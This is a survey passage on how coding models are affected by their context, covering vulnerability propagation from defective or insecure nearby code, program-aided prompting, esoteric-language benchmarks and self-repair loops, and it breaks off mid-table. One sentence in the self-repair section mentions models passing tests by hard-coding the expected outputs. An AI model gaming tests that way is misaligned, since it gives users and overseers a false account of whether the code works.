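Bad code in the prompt still has a large effect. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Comment Traps*, cut a defective piece of code out of each of 1,000 Python files and put it back near the gap as a comment. They then asked the coding assistants GitHub Copilot and Cursor, using GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to fill the gap. The comment raised the number of defects in the new code by 21% to 25% on average, depending on the assistant and model, and by up to 58% when it was in the worst position. Telling the assistants not to refer to the commented-out code removed at most 22% of the defects.

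Commented-out code without defects led to fewer defects than defective commented-out code did, so extra text alone doesn't explain the effect. Defects still increased when Huang and colleagues deleted the second half of the comment, so word-for-word copying doesn't explain it either.

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent counterpart to the Codex experiment. They tested coding agents, which explore a project's files and edit them with little supervision. In 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects, they removed code where a memory-safety flaw had once occurred and asked the agent to write the missing code. They kept each task the same and varied whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure or insecure.

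All five models did much worse when the similar code was insecure. The share of attempts that built successfully and avoided the original flaw fell by 25 to 49 percentage points. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. The drop grew to between 39 and 55 points when the prompt told agents to follow the project's style, and shrank to between 11 and 32 points when the prompt warned them not to copy bugs or gave a general reminder about security.

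GPT-5.6 Sol's 91% shows that it could write the secure version. Sun and colleagues also asked three of the models whether their insecure code contained any bugs, and the models identified the relevant flaw 70% of the time on average. This comes closer to testing the condition that Chen and colleagues assumed, though finding a flaw on request is easier than avoiding it unprompted. The models usually explained that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. Such explanations may not reflect the real cause, but the controlled comparison supports them here.

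Newer models, however, seem mainly to copy patterns that fit the task, whereas Codex wrote worse code even after unrelated functions with unrelated bugs. In a second set of 96 tasks, agents wrote web applications alongside finished ones that they didn't need to use. Compared with having no finished applications present, insecure ones lowered the share of correct and secure programs by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. But flaws of a kind that could not occur in the new application had only small and inconsistent effects. A model's own failed attempt can also serve as a bad example if it stays in the prompt.

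Other studies find more resistance to bad context. *SoK* (2025) showed models either the vulnerable or the corrected version of 200 functions. Models that saw the corrected versions reproduced flaws no less often. One example may be too few to make a difference, since Sun and colleagues found that the effect grew as they increased the number of neighbouring applications from one to five. *CodeCrash* (2025) tested whether 17 models could follow code that contained misleading natural-language cues. Larger and newer models coped better and three reasoning models did best, but plausible false cues could still mislead them.

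Training models to follow instructions has probably weakened the general effect that Chen and colleagues found, but the evidence is indirect because none of these studies repeats the Codex experiment on the same model before and after such training. There is clearer evidence that instructions now work better. The comment in the Codex experiment helped only a little, while a warning or a security reminder made a substantial difference for the models that Sun and colleagues tested. Warnings can also make models less likely to use good code. In the web application tasks, agents told to be careful with existing code benefited less from neighbouring secure code than agents told to follow its style.

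## Changing the form of the answer: reasoning tasks in Python, and programs in rare languages

A model that fails a task in one form may solve it in another. Codex got many school arithmetic problems wrong when it had to work out the result itself, but it could often write a short Python program that computed the right answer. But in early 2026, models that could solve a problem in Python usually failed when they had to use a programming language that few people use.

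### Letting an interpreter do the arithmetic

In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) tested program-aided prompting on a later version of Codex. The prompt contains a few word problems, each followed by a short program that works out the answer. The model writes a similar program for a new problem, and a Python interpreter runs it to compute the result. The examples leave out the final answers, so the model never has to produce one.

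One problem concerns a bakery that bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and takes back 6 unsold loaves from a shop. A correct program for the number left would be:

```python
loaves_baked = 200
sold_morning = 93
sold_afternoon = 39
loaves_returned = 6
answer = loaves_baked - sold_morning - sold_afternoon + loaves_returned
```

The interpreter returns 74. In the paper's illustration of chain-of-thought prompting, where the examples show reasoning in words, the model wrote 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. Its arithmetic was right, but it subtracted the returned loaves instead of adding them. An interpreter can't fix that mistake, because a program with the same wrong sign would also give 62. It does prevent calculation slips. If the bakery had baked 4,207,318 loaves, only the first line of the program would change, and the interpreter would still get the right answer, 4,207,192.

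Gao and colleagues made a harder version of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, by replacing one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits. These are the percentages that Codex solved:

| Form of the answer | Original problems | Large numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 19.7 | 5.0 |
| Reasoning in words, then the answer | 65.6 | 23.1 |
| Program, run by an interpreter | 72.0 | 61.2 |

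To find out whether the large numbers confused Codex about what to do or were just hard to calculate with, the team compared its reasoning in words on 25 problems with and without them. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 of the problems, so the calculation was the main difficulty. Putting large numbers in the prompt's examples did not help.

The 61.2% score reflects the work of both Codex and Python, since Python did the arithmetic. But Codex still had to choose the right operations, and it could do so more often than the 23.1% score suggested. Program-aided prompting therefore suits models that are better at writing a function than at predicting its output, as Google's were in 2021.

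On the original problems, sampling more answers closed most of the gap between worded reasoning and programs. When Gao and colleagues took the most common of 40 answers to each problem, worded reasoning scored 78.0% and programs 80.4%.

### Code-like prompts with nothing to run

Writing a prompt as code might help even if nobody runs the code. Zhang, Dugan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Curious Case of Code Prompts*, compared code and text prompts on 12 tasks, including question answering, summarization and judging the sentiment of reviews. In one task, the model had to say which of two steps toward a goal comes first. The text prompt gave the goal and steps in sentences, while the code prompt stored them in variables named `goal`, `step0` and `step1` and ended with a variable for the model to fill in.

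The benefit varied by task. With the version of Codex used in *PAL*, the code prompt raised accuracy at ordering steps from 62.2% to 72.7%, but lowered it from 92.4% to 89.8% on a related task built from the same how-to articles, matching steps to goals. Text prompts did better on nine of the 12 tasks. On step ordering, the best and worst of four code styles differed by nearly 14 percentage points, more than the difference between code and text.

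Zhang, Dugan and colleagues found no simple rule for predicting which tasks would benefit. Their results are now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI had withdrawn general access to that Codex model before the paper appeared.

### CodeAdapt: alternating between text and code

In *PAL*, the model wrote one program and never received its output. In *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) let the model work on a problem over several messages, each of which can contain reasoning, Python code or both. Software runs the code, keeps its variables for later turns, and returns the output along with the remaining budget. The model can then write more code, change its plan or answer. It has up to ten turns, four minutes of computation and 16,000 output tokens per problem.

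In one example, the model had to write a paragraph of four sentences, each ending with a given word. It drafted the paragraph, checked the endings with code, found a mistake and corrected it.

This loop is an existing framework called CodeAct. The new method, CodeAdapt, adds two solved examples to the prompt, which the model produces itself from five practice problems:

1. The model tries each practice problem six times, and an automatic checker scores the attempts. If an attempt falls short of a perfect score, the model can try once more with that attempt in view.
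2. The three best attempts at each problem go into the prompt one at a time, and the model tries the other four problems with each of them.
3. The software averages each attempt's own score with the scores it led to on the other problems. It picks the best attempt for each problem and keeps the top two overall.

The first step takes 30 attempts, not counting retries, and the second takes 60. The second step is included because a correct solution may depend on luck or on a trick that works for only one problem. For one model, the whole procedure cost less than $25 across eight tasks. No person or stronger model wrote the examples, so the model could already come up with the strategies in them.

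The study paired four ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The table gives average scores over all 918 test problems:

| Ordinary model | Reasoning in words | CodeAct, no examples | CodeAdapt | Paired reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 47.3 | 67.2 | 54.7 (DeepSeek R1) |
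| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.7 | 48.6 | 63.9 | 53.0 (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite Thinking) |
| Qwen 3 30B Instruct | 49.8 | 48.3 | 59.6 | 63.8 (Qwen 3 30B Thinking) |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 29.4 | 35.9 | 53.4 | 48.9 (QwQ 32B) |

With CodeAdapt, three of the four ordinary models beat their reasoning counterparts. The gain of up to 22.9% reported in the abstract is relative; DeepSeek V3's lead over R1 was 12.5 percentage points.

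The results varied a lot by task. These are averages over the four pairs:

| Task | Reasoning in words | CodeAct, no examples | CodeAdapt | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench: follow precise instructions | 35.2 | 41.1 | 50.3 | 42.1 |
| Collie: write text under constraints | 26.5 | 41.9 | 53.6 | 39.5 |
| MuSR: track objects through a story | 56.2 | 48.9 | 62.8 | 53.7 |
| Creativity: list unrelated words | 76.1 | 73.8 | 83.9 | 75.9 |
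| Typos: correct misspellings | 52.3 | 46.9 | 70.2 | 57.8 |
| Countdown: reach a target number | 39.7 | 31.3 | 89.5 | 81.6 |
| AIME: competition mathematics | 35.0 | 47.9 | 48.8 | 71.8 |
| Zebra: logic puzzles | 51.2 | 54.5 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

CodeAdapt did best on six tasks and tied on the logic puzzles, but the reasoning models were far ahead in competition mathematics.

In the Countdown task, a model must combine the numbers from 1 to 10, using each exactly once, to reach a given target. DeepSeek V3 solved 22.1% of these problems by reasoning in words and only 12.6% when it could also run Python. When the Python prompt included two examples that the software chose only for their own scores, the model solved 14.7%. With two examples that had also helped on other practice problems, it solved 71.6%. A tester who had tried only the first three setups would have concluded that Python didn't help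 DeepSeek V3 on this task.

Code and self-made examples also worked much better together than either did alone. With each task weighted equally, DeepSeek V3 averaged 44.7 with reasoning in words, 50.1 with self-made examples but no code, 50.6 with code but no examples, and 70.1 with both. The pattern was the same for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The models used Python for more than calculation. Gemini wrote about 80% of its reasoning on logic puzzles in code, but only about 10% on the creativity task, where CodeAdapt still helped. On that task, the examples alone raised DeepSeek V3's score from 76.3 to 81.9, and adding code raised it to 86.5.

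These results are good evidence that the ordinary models could do more than their first scores suggested, because their weights never changed. They are weaker evidence about which kind of model is better, because the reasoning models had neither Python nor solved examples and might also have improved with them. The two Gemini models are also different versions, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

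### EsoLang-Bench: five strategies in five rare languages

Models have seen a great deal of Python in training, which helps explain why moving a task into Python can raise their scores. In March 2026, Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, tested languages that models have rarely seen. They chose five esoteric languages, which people design as curiosities rather than for practical work:

- Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents.
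- Befunge-98 lays the program out on a grid, and execution can turn left, right, up or down.
- Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda builds programs out of a few basic functions.
- Shakespeare programs look like the script of a play.

GitHub had 684,596 projects tagged as Python when the researchers counted, but only 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare. All five rare languages can in principle express any program Python can.

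The benchmark has 80 problems, ranging from adding two integers to classic algorithms, and a solution must pass all six of its tests. The best models solved every problem in Python and in JavaScript. Sharma and Chopra then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the esoteric languages. The table gives GPT-5.4's scores in percent, with the average over all five models and languages in the last column:

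| Prompting strategy | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Unlambda | Shakespeare | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language documentation only | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Documentation and three solved examples | 2.5 | 8.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Up to five tries with interpreter feedback | 6.2 | 11.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Feedback plus advice from a critic | 3.8 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
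| Separate planner, coder and critic | 5.0 | 8.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Interpreter feedback, which included error messages and the expected output, helped the most. Adding a critic, a second model call that could comment on the failed program but not write code, doubled the number of calls per try without improving on the raw feedback. With documentation alone, taking eight samples instead of one raised GPT-5.4's score on Befunge-98 from 5.0% to 8.8% in a separate run at a higher temperature. All the solved problems came from the easiest of four difficulty levels.

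In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 mostly wrote valid code, but it often did the wrong thing. In the other three languages, between 70% and 100% of its programs broke the language's rules and never ran.

The paper's full title presents the benchmark as a test of "genuine reasoning". Sharma and Chopra concluded that the models' problem-solving skill did not carry over to unfamiliar languages, and that the small gain from few-shot prompting reflected "a real capability ceiling rather than a single-sample artefact". However, all five strategies they used to elicit that skill required the model to write the esoteric program itself, with no workspace in which to run other code.

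### Agents that wrote Python first

Three months later, the same two researchers and a colleague gave most of these problems to coding agents (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*). They kept four of the languages and left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Each agent worked through a language's 80 problems in one session, in which it could edit files, use a command line and keep its work from earlier problems. It could run its programs any number of times and submit up to three solutions per problem. Unlike the models in the first test, the agents never saw the expected outputs.

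GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 appear in both studies. The table compares their best score under any of the five prompting strategies with their score as agents, in percent:

| Language | GPT-5.4, prompted | GPT-5.4, agent | Kimi K2.5, prompted | Kimi K2.5, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2 | 98.8 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2 | 100 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 100 | 0 | 31.3 |
| Shakespeare | 2.5 | 100 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

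The comparison for Kimi is less certain, because the later paper's settings list a different version, Kimi K2 Thinking. Among the Claude models, which only the second study tested, Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%, Sonnet 4.6 66.3% and Haiku 4.5 24.7%. The choice of scaffold seems to have mattered little for the strongest agents. GPT-5.4 solved 79 Brainfuck problems in OpenAI's coding tool and 77 in another company's.

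In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often used metaprogramming, which means writing a program that writes another program. In Brainfuck, `>` moves one cell to the right and `[-]` sets the current cell to zero, so the code to clear cell 5 from cell 2 is `>>>[-]`. Anyone writing by hand has to keep track of the current cell through thousands of such symbols. GPT-5.4 wrote a Python class that kept track of the current cell, so that `clear(5)` worked out the moves and added the symbols to the program.

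Opus 4.6 switched to this method partway through its session. It wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand and then had to add two integers, which is hard in Brainfuck because numbers arrive one character at a time and a cell can't hold a value above 255. Its 1,884-byte handwritten program failed. It then wrote a Python library that handled signs, digits and carrying, and used it to generate a 24,500-byte program that passed all six tests. It reused the library for later problems. The prompt had not suggested this, and the agent wrote the library itself, unlike scaffolds that contain people's own knowledge of a task.

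Sharma and colleagues then told the two strongest agents to write the esoteric code directly. In Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. The agents also lost the command line in this version, so some of the drop may come from not having it for other uses, such as testing scripts. GPT-5.4 did about as well without Python, solving 77 problems when it had to write its generators in JavaScript and 79 in Rust.

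The researchers also tried to pass the method on to weaker agents. One version of the prompt described the strategy in detail, and another added a small library of working code, taken mainly from Opus 4.6's session. The library had general tools but no solved problems. These are the numbers of problems solved, out of 80:

| Agent | Language | Usual prompt | Written advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
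| Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini could use the tools but had not built them, even with instructions, so their higher scores are partly due to the stronger agents' work. Haiku 4.5 did not improve with the library, so the library did not simply supply the answers.

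### An understated ability or a different task

The agents' scores could mean that the first test understated what GPT-5.4 could do, or that the agents turned the task into an easier one. The results in the Shakespeare language are the best evidence for the first explanation. GPT-5.4's score there rose from 2.5% to 100%, even though the strongest agents could write Shakespeare programs directly and did not rely mainly on generators.

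The Brainfuck results support both explanations. Without a generator, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 problems (36%), compared with 6.2% in the first test, so the first test understated even its ability to write Brainfuck by hand. The further rise to 98.8% depended on the generator and the command line.

It isn't clear which change mattered most for direct writing. The agents had more chances to run and submit programs, could save their work, and had a reference card of useful patterns and common mistakes. When the researchers allowed only three trial runs and one submission per problem, every agent's score fell, but their ranking stayed broadly the same. The rules for Whitespace may also have differed. Sharma and Chopra describe an interpreter that rejected visible characters, while the later prompt describes one that ignores them.

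Whether generating Brainfuck from Python counts as the same task depends on the purpose of the test. A company with a private programming language needs programs that work, so it would not mind if a model wrote them with a generator, much as human programmers use compilers. Someone who wants to know whether a model can reason directly in an unfamiliar notation learns more from the 36%.

Writing the generator still required some understanding of Brainfuck. The agent had to find sequences of symbols that copy a number, carry a digit or make a choice, and fix them when they failed. But the method moves most of the problem into a familiar language, as *PAL* did with word problems. The agents' success therefore fits Sharma and Chopra's view that models depend heavily on familiar languages, but it contradicts a capability ceiling near 11% for GPT-5.4. That figure is at most a limit on what those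 five prompting strategies could bring out.

Haiku 4.5's low scores are stronger evidence that it lacks the ability. It solved about 5% of the Brainfuck problems no matter how many times it could run its code, and hardly more with a library that helped Sonnet 4.6 solve 80%. The researchers did not try the library on Kimi K2.5, so Kimi's low scores are weaker evidence.

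## Repairing code from error messages, compared with starting again

Interpreter feedback helped the most of the five prompting strategies in EsoLang-Bench, but it also gave the models up to five tries instead of one. The extra tries might have helped even without the error messages. Researchers have studied this in Python by comparing self-repair, in which a model rewrites its failed program after seeing feedback, with resampling, in which it writes a new program from the original prompt.

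### The repair loop

A basic repair loop works like this:

1. The model writes a program from the problem description.
2. Software runs the program against unit tests.
3. If every test passes, the loop stops.
4. If a test fails, the software puts the problem, the failed program and the error message into a new prompt.
5. The model writes a new version, and the loop goes back to step 2 unless the attempts have run out.

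For a model M and a problem p, let cᵢ be the program from round i and eᵢ the error it caused. Then:

c₀ = M(p)

cᵢ = M(p, cᵢ₋₁, eᵢ₋₁)

In resampling, every round is just M(p). The model's weights stay the same in both.

Suppose that a model has to write a function that checks whether a number is prime, and that it writes the first five lines below. The last two lines are the tests:

```python
def is_prime(n):
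    for d in range(2, math.isqrt(n) + 1):
        if n % d == 0:
            return False
    return True

assert is_prime(7) == True
assert is_prime(1) == False
```

Python 3.10 stops with this traceback, which lists the lines it was running when the error occurred:

```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "/tmp/attempt.py", line 7, in <module>
    assert is_prime(7) == True
  File "/tmp/attempt.py", line 2, in is_prime
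    for d in range(2, math.isqrt(n) + 1):
NameError: name 'math' is not defined
```

The model adds `import math` and a blank line at the top. The first test now passes, but the second fails:

```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "/tmp/attempt.py", line 10, in <module>
    assert is_prime(1) == False
AssertionError
```

The first traceback shows the missing module and the line that needs it, while the second shows only the test. The function never checks for numbers below 2, and the model has to work that out before it can add the check.

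### Self-Debugging

In the Google study of 2021, people read the failed programs and wrote the feedback. An early method that automated this was Self-Debugging, which Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, tested on Codex, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an open model called StarCoder. (This is a different Chen from the lead author of the Codex paper.) They used few-shot prompting to show the models how to correct a program, and compared several kinds of feedback:

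- Simple feedback is one sentence telling the model that its program is wrong.
- Unit-test feedback adds the failed test and the program's actual result.
- With explanation, the model also describes its code line by line. Programmers call this "rubber duck debugging", after the habit of explaining code to a toy duck.
- With a trace, the model also writes out what it thinks the program does at each step. These are the model's own predictions, since nobody records the real values.

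One example is a Python translation of a C++ function that counts the zeros at the end of a factorial. For the input 9, it should return 1, but it returned 1.8 because dividing two integers in C++ gives a whole number, while Python's `/` keeps the fraction. Once the feedback included the 1.8, the fix was to replace `/` with `//`, Python's whole-number division.

These are the percentages of problems solved on MBPP, Google's collection of short Python tasks, and on translation from C++:

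| Method | Codex, MBPP | GPT-4, MBPP | Codex, translation | GPT-4, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 61.4 | 72.8 | 80.4 | 77.3 |
| One fresh sample after a failure | 65.4 | 77.0 | 84.5 | 80.0 |
| Simple feedback | 68.2 | 78.8 | 89.3 | 80.9 |
| Unit test | 69.4 | 80.6 | 91.6 | 88.8 |
| Unit test and explanation | 69.8 | 80.4 | 92.5 | 90.4 |
| Unit test and trace | 70.8 | 80.2 | 87.9 | 89.5 |

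On MBPP, most of the gain came from simple feedback, which contains no details of what went wrong. Codex gained 6.8 points from simple feedback and at most another 2.6 from more detailed feedback. The details mattered much more when GPT-4 translated code. Simple feedback raised its score by 3.6 points, and adding the test results raised it by another 7.9, probably because running the code exposes differences between the two languages.

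Chen, Lin and colleagues concluded that self-debugging works better than discarding a failed program and sampling another. But their comparison allowed only one fresh sample, while self-debugging could run for up to ten turns, although most successful repairs took three or fewer. On MBPP, the fresh sample had an advantage too, because all three tests were used to decide whether the model needed it, while self-debugging used only one.

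The loop worked less well when the models had to judge their programs without running them. With simple feedback and no execution, Codex scored 57.6% on MBPP, lower than with a single attempt. GPT-4 still improved, but only to 76.0%.

### Gains over five attempts

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, tested the basic loop on seven newer models. Each had one attempt and up to four repairs, with a short prompt that contained the error and asked for a corrected function. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval and on a cleaned-up set of 257 MBPP problems:

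| Model | HumanEval, first attempt | After one repair | After four | MBPP, first attempt | After one repair | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 73.2 | 76.8 | 55.6 | 66.9 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 89.6 | 93.3 | 67.7 | 86.4 | 90.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 | 84.8 | 89.6 | 65.4 | 77.4 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2 | 91.5 | 93.9 | 72.0 | 85.6 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.7 | 70.8 | 81.7 | 88.3 |
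| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 63.8 | 86.8 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 82.9 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 85.2 | 92.2 |

Every model improved by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP. The first two repairs produced 76% to 95% of the gain.

The wording of the repair prompt also mattered. With two repairs, Llama 3.3 70B gained 6.7 points from the short prompt and 12.2 from one that asked it to work out the cause of the error first. Some of that difference may be noise, because the model's first-attempt score varied from 81.1% to 84.1% between runs with the same initial prompt.

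Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most from repair on HumanEval, partly because its first score was too low. It sometimes mixed its reasoning with its code, and the software that extracts the program from the response couldn't always separate them. Arimbur found the same problem in Qwen3 32B, which can run with or without extended reasoning. With reasoning on, the model's first-attempt score fell from 87.8% to 75.0% and its gain from repair rose from 4.9 points to 14.0, but its final score fell from 92.7% to 89.0%. Much of the extra gain came from recovering programs that the software had garbled, so the larger gain doesn't show that reasoning made the model better at repairing code.

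Another difficulty is that the same tests supplied the error messages and decided the score. A failed test can reveal what the problem description left out, such as the order of a function's inputs. Chen, Lin and colleagues found that switching the order of the inputs or matching their types would fix over 10% of the first programs on MBPP. Arimbur's first prompt gave only the function's signature and description, without the tests that Google's researchers had included in 2021. Some of the large gain on MBPP may therefore come from learning what the task was. A model can also pass by hard-coding the expected outputs, as Google's models sometimes did in 2021.

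### Why wrong answers are harder to fix than crashes

Across the seven models, the loop repaired about 77% of name errors on HumanEval, such as the missing `math` module above, and about 66% of syntax errors, where the program isn't valid Python. Assertion errors, where the program runs but gives a wrong answer, were the most common, and the loop repaired only about 45% of them.

*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (Zhang and Kothari, 2026) reports a similar pattern on 32 hard problems from LeetCode, an interview-practice site. An error was counted as fixed if the next program passed more tests, even if it still failed some. By that looser standard, models fixed 88% of compile errors in Java but about 35% of wrong answers and about 20% of cases where the program was too slow. The two reasoning models fixed over half of their wrong answers, while the two ordinary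 models fixed between 24% and 31%.

Information theory helps explain why wrong answers are hard. In *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, Adnan and Kuhn (2026) treat repair as a search for one faulty line L. If the program has 32 lines and each is equally likely to be the faulty one, finding it takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information. A bare verdict that the program failed can supply at most one bit. The program's output usually supplies more, and a full record of its variables at every step can supply more again:

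I(L; verdict) ≤ I(L; output) ≤ I(L; full record)

Here I(L; x) is the average number of bits that x provides about L. The inequalities hold because the full record determines the output, and the output determines the verdict. The inequalities limit how much a model could learn from each kind of feedback, but a model may not use all of that information, and a long record may even distract it.

Without a record of the program's intermediate values, the model has to work them out itself. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it will get 50 steps in a row right only about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰).

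### Feedback or extra attempts

A repair loop would appear to work even if the model ignored every error message, because each round is also another attempt. Suppose that a model has a 90% chance of solving each problem in the easy half of a test and a 10% chance for each problem in the hard half. Its first attempt solves 50% of them, and nine-tenths of the failures are hard problems. If the model then writes up to four fresh programs for each failed problem, the share it solves is:

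0.1 × (1 − 0.1⁴) + 0.9 × (1 − 0.9⁴) ≈ 0.41

Resampling would therefore "repair" 41% of the failures without any feedback. In Arimbur's experiment, the loop eventually repaired 30% to 73% of each model's failed HumanEval problems, but those figures alone don't show how much the error messages contributed.

The LeetCode study also doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. Zhang and Kothari picked the 32 problems that models had failed most often. DeepSeek-R1 had solved none of them on its first attempt, but solved 68.8% within ten rounds of feedback at the best settings. Zhang and Kothari did not test ten fresh attempts, and they raised the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9 for some models.

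Arimbur compared repair with resampling for four models on HumanEval. Llama 3.1 8B did better with five fresh samples (79.9%) than with repair (76.8%). Repair did better for Llama 3.3 70B, by 93.3% to 90.9%, and for Llama 4 Scout, by 89.6% to 86.0%. Qwen3 32B scored 92.7% with both methods. But the repair loop ran at temperature 0 and the fresh samples at 0.8, so the two methods differed in more than feedback.

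Arimbur also found that repair used fewer tokens than resampling. With Llama 3.3 70B, it used 112,000 compared with 231,000. Much of that saving came from stopping work on a problem once a program passed. The repair loop generated 236 programs for the 164 problems, while resampling generated five for every problem, or 820 in total. Resampling can also stop early if there are tests to run.

The first careful comparison at equal cost was by Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*. They tested Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval and on 300 problems from APPS, the harder collection that OpenAI had used for Codex. The model first wrote several programs. If none passed, it wrote one or more explanations of what was wrong with each, with a corrected program to go with each explanation. With n first programs and r repairs of each, the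 total is:

k = n + n × r

One experiment compared repair with the pass@k of the same number of fresh programs, using GPT-4 on APPS problems at a temperature of 0.8. Repair helped slightly when GPT-4 wrote ten first programs for each problem and repaired each once, giving a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. It hurt slightly when GPT-4 wrote two first programs and repaired each ten times, giving a pass rate 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs.

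Olausson and colleagues think variety among the first programs explains this. With more first programs, it is more likely that one is nearly right and easy to fix, whereas ten repairs of a program that uses the wrong method may all fail.

The best repair settings beat resampling by a relative margin of up to 8% for GPT-4 on APPS and 10% for Code Llama on HumanEval. With small budgets, there was often no gain. Measuring the budget in programs favours repair somewhat, because the written explanations use tokens too. The trends were similar when the researchers counted tokens instead.

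### Better feedback from a stronger model or a person

A model that can't tell what is wrong with its program may still be able to fix it once somebody explains the mistake. Olausson and colleagues tested this by having one model write the explanation and another write the code. GPT-3.5 did better on APPS when GPT-4 explained its errors, and Code Llama did better with explanations from either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In every such pairing, and at every budget, the weaker model did better than when it explained its own errors or started again with new samples.

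They then asked 16 programmers to comment on 40 failed programs by GPT-4. Each program received two comments, and GPT-4 wrote 25 repairs based on each. For comparison, it did the same with two of its own explanations. The table gives the percentage of repairs that passed every test:

| Source of the explanation | Introductory | Interview | Competition | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42.6 | 19.3 | 3.7 | 33.3 |
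| Programmers | 62.2 | 45.7 | 14.7 | 52.6 |

GPT-4's explanations were obviously wrong in 32 of 80 cases, compared with seven for the programmers. Only two of the programmers' comments contained code or pseudocode, so GPT-4 was not simply copying a solution from them.

This is good evidence that GPT-4 could correct many mistakes that it couldn't find on its own. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 could have solved the problems alone. Finding the mistake is part of solving a problem, and some comments suggested a different overall method, which may be most of the solution to a competition problem.

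### What the failed program does to the next attempt

A repair prompt usually contains the failed program, the error and an instruction to try again. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) tested these parts separately to find out which ones help. The study used three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on versions of HumanEval and MBPP with many additional tests.

The 290 units in the study were pairs of a problem and a model. In each, the model had already written eight programs for the problem and none had passed the original tests, which İşcan calls public. The model then wrote four new programs under each of five conditions, or arms. A unit counted as solved if one of the four passed both the public tests and the additional, hidden ones:

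| What the prompt contained besides the problem | Units solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 26 |
| Failed program and facts from running it | 26 |
| Facts only | 15 |
| Failed program and general advice (placebo) | 11 |
| Failed program only | 8 |

The facts were up to six public test cases that the program had failed. All three prompts that included a failed program also told the model that its solution had failed and asked for a corrected, different one.

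Resampling solved 25 units that prompting with the failed program alone did not, and the reverse happened seven times. Only these 32 units, called discordant, distinguish the two arms. If the arms worked equally well, each discordant unit would be equally likely to favour either arm, and the probability of a result at least this favourable to resampling would be about 0.1%. Seeing the failed program therefore almost certainly made these models do worse.

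Adding the facts to the program made up for the loss. The prompt with both solved 21 units that the program alone did not, and missed three that the program alone solved. But it did no better overall than resampling. Each solved 26 units, with only six in common, so a tester who tried only one would have missed 20 units that the other solved. Two separate runs of resampling would also have solved somewhat different units, though.

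The placebo arm tests whether the facts helped because of what they contained. Adding a list of facts also makes the prompt longer and changes its layout, and either could affect the model. For the placebo, İşcan kept the same failed program, instruction and layout, but replaced the facts with the same number of general statements about what a good solution requires. The two prompts had different outcomes on 29 units, and the real facts did better on 22 of them. The prompts still differed somewhat in length and vocabulary.

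İşcan also tested the instruction without any failed program. This prompt solved 23 units, close to the 26 for resampling, so the instruction probably did little harm. The failed program could have done harm through its content or by roughly tripling the length of the prompt.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, provides evidence that the content matters. Verma tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder on 378 MBPP problems, with up to eight retries after a failure. The table gives the percentage solved:

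| Prompt for the retries | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Original problem only (resampling) | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
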